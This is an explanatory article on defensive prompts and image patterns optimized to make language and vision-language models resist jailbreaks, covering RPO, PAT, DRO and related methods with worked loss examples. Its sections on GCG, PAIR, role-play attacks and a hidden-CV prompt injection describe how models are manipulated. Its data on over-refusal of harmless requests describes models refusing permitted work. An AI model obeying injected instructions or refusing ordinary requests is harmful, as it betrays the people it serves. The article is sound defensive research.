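# Adversarially optimized inputs as a defense for language and vision-language models

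## How an input is optimized, and who controls which part of it

An adversarially optimized input is text, a set of numbers or an image pattern that a computer search has adjusted step by step until it pushes a machine-learning model toward a chosen behavior. Attackers use such searches to make chatbots answer harmful requests, but the same kind of search can find inputs that make a model refuse them. The model's operator adds one of these "defensive inputs", which can be a short string, a few learned vectors or a faint image pattern, to what each user sends. This makes the model harder to misuse without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers can also train a model on the attacks that a search finds. Researchers still dispute whether a defensive input works against an attacker who knows about it, and whether an input that protects one model will protect another.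 Another concern is that the defense itself gives attackers something new to exploit.

### What the model receives

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). The model stores an embedding, a vector often several thousand numbers long, for each token in its vocabulary. Starting from the embeddings of the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

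A vision-language model takes images as well as text. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the image into numerical features and a connector projects those features into the space of the word embeddings. The language model then processes the image and text together.

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further to refuse them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human judgment with a model's judgments of how well replies follow written principles. The trained model still refuses only with some probability, which a different input can lower.

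A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful prompts to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then reworked with eleven known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies to the reworked prompts than to the plain ones.

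In a prompt injection, the attacker can be someone other than the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in their CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model follows that instruction as if the recruiter had written it.

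### Who controls which part

Several parties write the input to a deployed model, and the security of a defensive input depends on which of them can change it. OpenAI's rules divide control of the input in a typical way.

| Part of the input | Who writes it | Standing under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The company that runs the model | Overrides developers and users; users may never see it |
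| Developer message | The business that builds an application on the model | Overrides the user |
| User message | The user, who may be an attacker | Applies unless it conflicts with a higher level |
| Web pages, files, tool results, quoted text | Anyone, including strangers | No authority by default |

"Provider" here means whoever occupies the first two rows, that is, whoever runs the model and can add material that the user cannot remove. The provider controls the defensive input. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the user submits a request with an attack string attached, and the developer's software adds a defensive prefix before the model processes anything. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes an attacker who can rewrite everything except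 the provider's own text and the special formatting tokens, within the model's maximum input length.

The defense depends on that exception, because an attacker who could delete the defensive string would face the undefended model. Defensive inputs therefore offer little protection against someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it themselves, because that person is the provider and can leave the string out.

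A defender who cannot delete an attacker's string may still be able to counteract it. According to David C, current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt; they predict the next token from all the preceding text. Developers try to train models to give system messages precedence over user messages, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect its rules. A defensive input therefore works by changing the model's probabilities, which the attacker's text also affects.

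### Three ways to search

Zhou and colleagues and Mo and colleagues both search for an input that lowers a loss, defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model refuses. In practice, they use the probability of one particular refusal text, such as "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request." If that sentence takes ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.85, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.2 and the loss is about 1.6. If a change to the defensive string raises each token's probability to 0.95, the sentence's probability rises to about 0.6 and the loss falls to about 0.5. The logarithm turns a long product into a sum, which is easier to handle. The loss also has a gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in any number in the input.

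Minimizing this loss alone can produce a useless string that makes the model refuse everything. To guard against this, Mo and colleagues add a second term, the loss on normal answers to harmless questions, and minimize a weighted sum of the two.

Ordinary text is the hardest input to search because tokens are discrete. The search cannot nudge a token slightly in a better direction, so it has to swap it for another. A string of 15 tokens over a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 480,000 single swaps, and scoring one swap exactly means running the model on every training prompt. The greedy coordinate gradient method (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published as an attack in 2023, reduces this work by first computing the gradient of the loss at each position of the string. Multiplying that gradient by the embedding of every vocabulary token gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the loss.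 *AutoPrompt* (2020), which found prompts for ordinary classification tasks, had already used this shortcut, which takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass through the model. GCG keeps the most promising candidates at each position, draws a random batch from them, runs the model on the batch to get true losses, adopts the best swap, and repeats. Mo and colleagues kept 256 candidates per position and tested 512 swaps at a time.

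For the string with the loss of 1.61, suppose the batch contains three candidates. The one ranked highest by the gradient forecast raises the refusal probability only to 0.25 when the model is run with it, a loss of 1.39. The second raises it to 0.6, a loss of 0.51, and the third lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.30, so the search adopts the second. The forecast was wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a swap is a large one, which makes the forecast good enough only for drawing up a shortlist. Because the search greedily takes the best swap available at each step, it can get stuck where two simultaneous swaps would help but neither helps alone. The loss doesn't reward grammar, so the result is often gibberish. This is a nuisance for attackers, because a filter can catch it, but not for the provider, which has no need to filter its own text.

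A soft prompt avoids the discreteness altogether. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a few trainable vectors, which need not match any word, in front of the embedded text. They trained these vectors by plain gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. Each of the 30,000 steps computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors and moved them slightly in the opposite direction. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, five such vectors came to 20,480 numbers. On that model, soft prompts matched full retraining on a set of language-understanding tasks unrelated to safety, and even a single vector worked well. The learned vectors mostly had no readable meaning. To use a soft prompt as a defense, the provider must be able to insert vectors after the vocabulary lookup, which a service that accepts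 only text does not permit. This access gives the defender a wider choice of inputs than an attacker who can only type and is therefore limited to the vocabulary.

Pixels, like soft prompts, vary almost continuously, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. The standard method for optimizing them is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack on image classifiers. Each round moves every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of the gradient. It then projects the result back into the permitted range by resetting any value that has moved too far from the original to the nearest limit. With brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 and a limit of 8, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the step is 3, three steps upward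 reach 129, and the projection resets the value to 128. An attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss on the correct output, while a defender changes them to lower it. In a vision-language model, the loss can be the same refusal loss as before, with the gradient traced back through the language model, the connector and the image encoder to the pixels.

Attackers limit the noise they add so that nobody notices the change, whereas defenders limit it so that the model can still recognize what the image shows. Some designs put the learned pattern around the image instead of over it. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) notes that an overlay disturbs the image itself, while a border requires shrinking the image, which loses detail.

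### Searching against an attacker

A defensive string that a search has tuned only on plain harmful requests may fail as soon as someone adds a jailbreak. The remedy is to put the attacker inside the search. Write d for the defensive input, x for a harmful request, a for whatever the attacker adds, and L for the refusal loss. The aim is then:

min over d of [ average over x of ( max over a of L(d, x, a) ) ]

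The inner search looks for the attack that does the most damage to the current defensive input. The outer search changes the defensive input to reduce that damage, and the two searches alternate. For example, suppose that with defensive string A the model refuses with probability 0.95 under one attack and 0.40 under another, giving losses of 0.05 and 0.92. With string B it refuses with probability 0.60 under both, giving a loss of 0.51 each time. String A has a slightly lower average loss, but min-max optimization selects string B because its worst loss is lower. This assumes that a real attacker will try both attacks and keep the one that works.

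The form comes from adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues wrote the same nested problem, except that their outer search changes the model's weights. Changing the weights takes far more computation, but it lets the defense adjust billions of numbers instead of some thousands. It also puts the protection inside the model, so nobody can leave it out by omitting a string. A defensive input is easier to reverse, and the provider can replace it overnight or use it for one application and not for another.

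The two published text defenses do not follow the formula exactly. In both, the inner search minimizes the attacker's loss, which is minus the log probability of a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", and the outer search minimizes the refusal loss. This is why Mo and colleagues call their problem "min-min". This version usually agrees with the formula because compliance and refusal compete for the same probability. The two can differ when an attack makes the model produce something that is neither, such as an evasive or garbled reply.

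A more serious limit is that the inner search finds only the worst attack it can reach. For images, Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this is good enough. They restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got similar final losses with no outliers, which suggested that gradient methods would not find anything much worse. Attacks on text are not confined to a comparable region. An attacker can use role-play, another language, a cipher or a long conversation, and an inner search over suffixes will miss most of these.

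### Origins in image classification

Helpful perturbations were studied on image classifiers before they were used on chatbots. An adversarial image is optimized to maximize a classifier's loss, and *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) minimized the loss instead. The method is meant for cases where the designer of a vision system also controls some of what it will see, such as a drone operator who can repaint the landing pad. A learned sticker covering 5% of an image raised a standard classifier's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image corruption, none of which were used to train the sticker. However, each sticker was made for one class of object, so whoever applied it already knew the correct class. The tests also used corruptions such as noise and blur, rather than perturbations chosen by an adversary.

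In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) learned one pattern per task, a frame 30 pixels wide, and added it to every image. With CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, this raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 54.2% to 78.2% without changing the model. The gain varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4% on photographs of house numbers but fell slightly on pet breeds.

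In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) put the adversary back into the optimization, applying the min-max form to a single universal pattern for a small image classifier. Without the pattern, the classifier was right on 94.92% of clean images and none of the attacked ones. With it, accuracy under attack rose to about 17%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 27.75%. They attributed this to one fixed pattern lacking the capacity to counter perturbations that an attacker tailors to each image. A set of ten patterns, one per class, did better (57.57% clean, about 34% under attack), but only after they added penalties to stop each pattern from pushing images of other classes toward its own class. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% under attack on the same dataset by adversarially training the weights, though with a different network.

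There is reason to expect the method to work better in language models, because a refusal string has to produce roughly one behavior for every harmful request, whereas a universal pattern for a classifier has to restore ten different correct answers. The drop in clean accuracy still has a close counterpart in language models. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) attributes the drop to the way the method of Chen and colleagues treats clean and attacked inputs alike, as a provider does by adding the same string to every message.

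### Measuring the result

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful or injected behavior. A lower rate is safer. Published rates are hard to compare for at least two reasons. First, they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) considers an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt. An attacker who can stop at the first success has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts and a 98% chance within 400. Second, another model usually judges whether a reply was harmful, and judges' error rates differ across the systems being tested. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), two systems with the same true success rate have measured rates of 46% and 60%. More attempts also mean more chances for judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags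 1% of safe replies, 90 attempts will produce at least one false success about 60% of the time, even if every reply is safe.

A model that refuses everything has a low ASR, so ASR must be reported with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Models typically over-refuse requests that share words with harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while another kept both figures below 1%. A defensive input that doubles a model's refusals may therefore not make the model any safer.

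Much also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access sees only its answers. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that a defense must be tested against such attacks, and notes that several language-model defenses with strong scores on fixed test sets failed once attackers could adapt. Mo and colleagues are more lenient, regarding robustness against a fully informed attacker as an ideal and holding that developers should aim for protection while the key parts of the defense stay secret. It is unclear how long a short string placed before every message can stay secret.

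An input transfers when it is optimized on one model and works on another. Transfer lets attackers search on a model they have downloaded and use the result on one they have not. Defenders also need transfer when they rent a model and cannot see its gradients. Mo and colleagues try to encourage it by summing the losses of several models during the search, which requires the models to tokenize text the same way.

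## Defensive text trained against jailbreaks: Robust Prompt Optimization and Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) both include attacks in the search for a defensive string. RPO, by Zhou and colleagues, places a suffix after the user's message, while PAT, by Mo and colleagues, places a prefix before it. Both methods appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, and both find their strings with GCG-style token swaps. They differ in the attacks they train against and in how they protect ordinary conversation. On the models whose gradients guided the search, average attack success rates fell to about 3% or less. RPO's model already resisted most of the attacks without any defense, so the suffix accounts for only part of its low rate.

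### How RPO builds its suffix

Zhou and colleagues ran their search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. They drew 25 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG, and optimized a single suffix of 20 tokens for all of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Append the current suffix to each request.
2. Attack the result in three ways and keep the jailbreak that makes a compliant opening most probable.
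3. With that jailbreak in place, make a GCG-style swap in the suffix to lower the total refusal loss over the 25 requests, shortlisting 256 tokens per position and testing 64 swaps.
4. Repeat for 500 steps, redoing the attacks only once every 50 steps.

One of the three attacks is GCG. Another is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, using the target's answers to improve each new attempt. The third is a popular role-play prompt shared on the website Jailbreak Chat. At each selection, RPO generates new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current suffix, while the role-play prompt stays the same.

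Suppose that for one request the compliant opening has a probability of 1% under GCG, 10% under PAIR and 4% under the role-play prompt. The attacker's losses are 4.6, 2.3 and 3.2, so RPO selects the PAIR rewrite, which has the lowest loss, and tunes the suffix against it for the next 50 steps. If this lowers the PAIR probability to 2% while the role-play probability stays at 4%, RPO selects the role-play prompt next. Switching targets keeps the suffix from specializing in one jailbreak. However, a 500-step run allows only ten selections, and the attack text stays fixed between them. Zhou and colleagues accept this because generating attacks takes a lot of computation.

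Finding the defensive suffix takes a few hours on one graphics processor, about one-eighth of the computation Zhou and colleagues needed to find a GCG attack suffix. They take this as a sign that the suffix strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse. That would also explain why one string could work against several kinds of jailbreak, but the evidence is indirect because they did not examine what the suffix changes inside the model.

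### Results on Llama-2-7B

JailbreakBench, the first of two test sets, contains 100 harmful requests. PAIR jailbroke the undefended Llama-2-7B on 4% of them and GCG on 2%, while the role-play prompt never succeeded. With the RPO suffix, none of the three attacks succeeded. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first time any model has been fully robust on the benchmark.

With the suffix, only four fewer requests succeeded under PAIR and two fewer under GCG. If the suffix had no effect, each of the four PAIR successes would have been equally likely with or without it, and all four would have occurred without it by chance one time in sixteen. Zhou and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of evaluation. An existing defense called SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt, already reduced both rates to 1%. RPO's clearer advantage on this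 model is that it requires less computation, since it adds 20 tokens to each message while SmoothLLM needs several extra runs of the model.

HarmBench is a harder test, with 400 harmful behaviors, some in categories the 25 training requests did not cover, such as copyright infringement. Zhou and colleagues used six of its attacks, including four that had not been used against the suffix before. Of these four, AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, TAP extends PAIR into a branching search, the few-shot attack has a language model write new attempts from earlier examples, and PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques.

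| Attack on Llama-2-7B | In RPO's training | ASR without suffix | ASR with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 31.9% | 6.7% |
| PAIR | Yes | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| TAP | No | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Few-shot | No | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| PAP | No | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 3.2% |

About two thirds of the drop in the average comes from GCG, which the suffix was trained against. Across the four attacks not used in training, the average fell from 4.2% to about 2%. This is some evidence that the suffix generalizes, but TAP, the most successful of the four, succeeded almost as often as before. Zhou and colleagues note that the suffix does not typically make a model fully robust.

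A suffix could reduce jailbreak success more on a model with weaker defenses. In an early version of the paper from January 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that RPO reduced the average success rate of 20 jailbreaks on Starling-7B from 84% to 8.66%. Starling is not among the six models tested in the later version, but Vicuna and two GPT models are. On those three, the suffix made using Llama-2 lowered success rates by widely varying amounts.

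### The effect on ordinary use

Zhou and colleagues measured the side effects with two general tests. MT-Bench gives a model's replies in multi-turn conversations a score out of 10, and MMLU measures the share of correct answers to questions across many academic subjects. Of the models in the table, they optimized the suffix only on Llama-2-7B.

| Model | MT-Bench without suffix | MT-Bench with suffix | MMLU without suffix | MMLU with suffix |
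|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.18 | 6.05 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 5.96 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.32 | 7.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Knowledge scores hardly changed, but MT-Bench conversation scores fell for every model, by 9% for Vicuna, 6% for GPT-3.5, about 2% for Llama-2 and 1% for GPT-4. This is partly because models sometimes comment on the suffix. Asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model mentioned a possible typographical error at the end of the message before answering. This happened mainly with short messages, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer ones, because strong attacks also tend to be long. However, the suffix would then offer no protection against short jailbreaks.

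The search used only harmful requests, so the loss did not penalize a suffix that makes the model refuse everything. Zhou and colleagues were surprised to find no unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts, and again attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse only harmful ones. But neither MT-Bench nor MMLU focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, such as the question about killing a Python process, so the over-refusal rate on such requests is unknown.

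### What the guarantees establish

Zhou and colleagues also conclude from a theoretical analysis that their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness "even on unseen instructions and attacks". The analysis gives every reply a safety score between 0 and 1 and assumes that the attacker finds the lowest score within reach. They define the improvement, Diff, as the defended model's score minus the undefended model's.

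The first result is that the improvement is at least zero on the requests and attacks used to train the suffix. This assumes that the search finds the best possible suffix and that at least one available suffix does no harm. The result does not cover a greedy search that stops after 500 steps, and it allows for a suffix that has no effect.

Proposition 3.3 deals with an attack that the suffix has not met. Write τ for the attacker in training, ζ for the new attacker, X for a set of n requests and γ(τ) for the defense trained against τ. In the paper's fifth version, the proposition reads:

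Diff(X, γ(τ), ζ) ≥ Diff(X, γ(τ), τ) + (share of requests in X on which ζ is stronger than τ)

Zhou and colleagues say the defense may be less effective against a stronger new attacker. The formula implies the opposite, because a stronger new attacker increases the last term and so raises the guaranteed improvement.

The reversal comes from the definition of Diff for a new attacker, which subtracts the undefended model's score under the new attack from the defended model's score under the old one. Suppose the undefended model scores 0.6 under the old attack and the defended model scores 0.9, an improvement of 0.3. If a stronger attack lowers the undefended model's score to 0.2, the improvement becomes 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7. It would be 0.7 even if the new attack also lowered the defended model's score to 0.2, making the defense worthless, because the calculation does not include the defended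 model's score under the new attack.

The inequality also fails for weaker attacks, which the accompanying explanation treats as the safe case. If the undefended model scores 0.8 under the new attack, Diff is 0.9 minus 0.8, or 0.1, but the proposition requires it to be at least 0.3. The error is in the last line of the proof, which replaces a difference between two scores, which can be negative, with a nonnegative count of requests.

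Theorem 3.4 extends the claim to new requests drawn from the same distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Diff(P, γ(τ), ζ) ≥ Diff(X, γ(τ), τ) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + np

where p is the probability that the new attacker is stronger on a random request. The last term has the same reversed sign and is also too large by a factor of n, because the expected share of such requests is p. With RPO's 25 requests and p at 0.2, the term comes to 5, although two scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

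The square-root term accounts for luck in the choice of requests. For 25 requests and 95% confidence it is about 0.24, so an apparent improvement of 30 percentage points would guarantee only about 6 on new requests, even against the old attack. The term is too small for RPO, because the printed definition gives each request its own best defense, whereas RPO uses one suffix for every request and selects it by its performance on those same 25. The textbook correction accounts for every suffix the search could have selected. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000^20 possible 20-token suffixes, and the term rises to about 2, which is more than the largest possible improvement, which is 1. The suffix may still work well on new requests, but the evidence for that has to come from tests such as HarmBench.

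A weaker claim does hold. The defended model's average score under a new attack is at least its average under the old attack, minus the share of requests on which it scores lower under the new attack, because the score on each of those requests can fall by at most 1. If the old average was 0.9 and the model scores lower on 30% of requests, the new average is at least 0.6. However, nobody knows that share for a jailbreak that does not exist yet, and finding it for an existing one requires running the attack. The theory therefore gives no assurance about unseen attacks beyond what the experiments show.

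### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT trains against one kind of attack. Mo and colleagues use a 15-token defensive prefix and a single 20-token attack string for all 25 harmful requests in the search. Each of the 100 rounds updates the attack string and then the prefix. The researchers obtained the target refusals by recording the model's answers to the plain requests, so the prefix only has to restore the model's normal reply during an attack. If a model complied with plain requests, this method would supply the wrong targets.

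For the harmless questions in PAT's loss, Mo and colleagues collected 100 that people had typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, together with normal answers, and sampled from them in each round. The weighted sum is

α × (loss on normal answers) + (1 − α) × (refusal loss under attack)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose one candidate prefix has a refusal loss of 0.3 and a loss of 2.0 on normal answers, while another has losses of 0.7 and 1.0. With α at 0.1, the totals are 0.47 and 0.73, so the search adopts the candidate that refuses more reliably. With α at 0.5, the totals are 1.15 and 0.85, and it adopts the one that answers harmless questions better.

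Mo and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied α on Vicuna-7B, an openly available chat model. A smaller α made attacks less successful but lowered the MMLU score. Lengthening the prefix also reduced attack success, eventually to near zero, but a very long prefix risked harming ordinary answers.

The main test used one prefix optimized on Vicuna-7B and another optimized on Llama-2-7B, each tested on its own model. The attacks included GCG, PAIR and TAP, all described earlier, as well as AutoDAN and ICA. This AutoDAN is a token search that also favors readable text, and is a different method from the AutoDAN in HarmBench. ICA puts examples of compliance with harmful requests before the actual request.

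| Measure | Vicuna-7B alone | Vicuna-7B with PAT | Llama-2-7B alone | Llama-2-7B with PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| ICA | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 47% | 1% |
| Average ASR | 70.8% | 1.8% | 32.6% | 0.8% |
| MT-Bench | 6.55 | 6.68 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| MMLU | 51.2% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

These models had much more room to improve than those tested with RPO, and the prefix worked against four attacks it was not trained on. Mo and colleagues also tested a self-reminder, which requires no search. It consists of a few hand-written sentences that instruct the model to put safety before helpfulness. On Llama-2-7B, the self-reminder reduced the average attack success rate to 1.4%, only 0.6 percentage points above PAT, though with lower MT-Bench and MMLU scores (6.60 and 48.9%). On Vicuna-7B,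 it changed none of the five attack success rates, while PAT nearly eliminated successful attacks. The case for optimizing a string is therefore much stronger on Vicuna.

The way Mo and colleagues counted successes makes the low figures somewhat less certain. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, they counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello" and "It seems". A reply that began "It seems your message contains a typo" and then gave harmful instructions would be counted as safe, and the RPO suffix shows that strings of this kind can prompt such remarks. The prefix also has an advantage under this rule, because it was trained to elicit refusal phrases, which the test then looked for. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. This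 avoids the problem with phrases but misses harmful replies that are slightly incomplete. The same rules applied to the undefended models, so they cannot account for a fall from 79% to 1% under PAIR, but the remaining risk may be higher than 1%.

### What each design gains and loses

The two papers' success rates do not show which method is better, because the two groups used different harmful requests, different language models to write the attacks and different judges. PAIR succeeded against the undefended Llama-2-7B 60% of the time in the tests by Mo and colleagues, but 4% of the time on JailbreakBench and 9.4% on HarmBench in those by Zhou and colleagues. Equally good defenses could produce a fall from 60% to 1% in one setup and from 4% to 0% in the other.

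RPO should protect against more kinds of jailbreak than PAT, because its suffix is optimized against gibberish, fluent rewrites and role-play in the same run. However, its inner search is slow and complicated, and it needs a second language model to write the PAIR attacks. PAT's attacker is simpler and changes in every round, but it only produces token strings of a fixed length. PAIR and TAP still had low success rates against PAT, which suggests that this narrow training was enough, at least against attackers who did not know about the prefix. Attacks on PAT succeeded considerably more often when the attackers did know about it, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard tests against fixed attack strings as a flawed way to evaluate defenses.

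PAT's loss on harmless questions appears to preserve conversational ability better than RPO's search on harmful requests alone. On Llama-2-7B, MT-Bench rose by 0.03 with PAT and fell by 0.13 with RPO. But the comparison is weak, because the undefended model scored 6.75 in one paper and 6.18 in the other, a gap several times larger than either change. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Mo and colleagues varied only α. They suggest that MT-Bench scores rose slightly because the prefix improves the model's logical abilities, while somewhat weakening its recall of facts. Scores did rise for coding and reasoning and fall for science and humanities, but changes this small could be noise. PAT's harmless training questions were ordinary web searches, and neither PAT nor RPO was tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

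The position of the string may also matter. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of a prefix is the same whatever the user writes next. A provider can compute that representation once and reuse it for every message. The representation of a suffix depends on the user's text, which may let it act differently on harmful and harmless requests, but the provider has to compute it again for each message. The extra computation is small for 15 or 20 tokens. Neither group tried its string in the other position.

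When RPO and PAT update the defensive string, they reward refusal but do not penalize compliance directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, put both aims into one loss:

total loss = refusal loss − 0.01 × ln(attacker's loss)

The second term falls as compliance becomes less likely, but its weight is so small that even a tenfold increase in the attacker's loss lowers the total by only 0.023. The term can therefore seldom affect which of two candidate suffixes the search adopts. The search also uses only plain AdvBench requests and the desired replies, without any jailbreaks.

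Kim and colleagues made their suffixes using two very small models and applied them to larger ones. The measured benefit depended heavily on which model judged the replies. On Mistral-7B, one suffix reduced the share of replies judged harmful from 59% to 53% according to GPT-3.5, and from 30% to 2% according to GPT-4.

Both RPO and PAT also stop adapting once the search ends, while an attacker using PAIR keeps learning from each refusal. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) instead keeps optimizing the defensive prompt during an attack. Successive attempts tend to be small variations on each other, and a prompt tuned on them could become too specialized, so the method damps updates that continue in the same direction as earlier ones. On three language models, it outperformed five existing defenses against five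 iterative jailbreak methods and improved answers to harmless requests.

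## Safety prompts tuned on a model's internal states: DRO and the Safety Operator

RPO and PAT score a candidate string by how probable it makes one refusal sentence. A search can instead use the model's internal state before it writes anything. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the activations at the last token of the input determine how the reply begins. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), from 2024, adjusts a safety prompt so that it changes these vectors one way for harmful requests and the opposite way for harmless ones. The Safety Operator, which Google researchers published in September 2026, is meant to strengthen the prompt's effect on harmful requests and cancel it on harmless ones. Both methods start from a safety prompt in ordinary words, and neither includes a jailbreak in its search.

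### What hand-written safety prompts change

A safety prompt is a few sentences, placed before the user's message, that tell the model to avoid harmful content. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, considered two explanations of why such prompts work. The first is that models fail to recognize harmful requests, and the prompt helps them do so. The second is that models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones but don't refuse often enough, and the prompt only makes refusal more likely.

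To decide between these, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of "How to" questions, each pair with one harmful and one harmless question that used the same verb. One pair was about how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The harmful and harmless questions had nearly the same average length, so neither length nor format could distinguish them. The researchers gave the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion weights each, first without a safety prompt and then with each of three hand-written ones, and recorded the top layer's activation at the last input token.

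Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. All three safety prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, partly toward the region where the model refuses, without noticeably widening the gap between them. The replies also shifted toward refusal. With Meta's standard safety prompt for Llama-2, the share of harmful questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 answered at least once in 20 attempts fell from 65% to 20%. The same prompt raised the share of harmless questions that Llama-2 refused at least once from 4% to 21%. Counting any lapse in 20 attempts overstates how often a user would see one, since only about 6% of Llama-2's individual replies to the harmless questions were refusals.

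Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found much the same in 13 more recent models. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

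d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, while a lower c means that it refuses more readily in general. The average c was 0.302 with system prompts that emphasized refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasized direct answers, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Prompts affected d′ less, and less consistently. More explicit rules lowered c further without reliably changing d′.

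For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the experiment, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. There is less evidence for the three frontier models, which received only 28 to 30 requests each for this analysis. A human rater who checked 105 of their replies agreed with the automatic labels on 69%.

Rewording a safety prompt therefore mostly trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, an optimized prompt has to raise d′.

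### How DRO trains a prompt

DRO begins by locating the direction in which a model becomes more likely to refuse. It takes the activations for the 200 questions, without a safety prompt and with each of the three, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. DRO keeps four of these directions. If x is an activation, a is a centering vector and V is the matrix whose columns are the four directions, the projection is:

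g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

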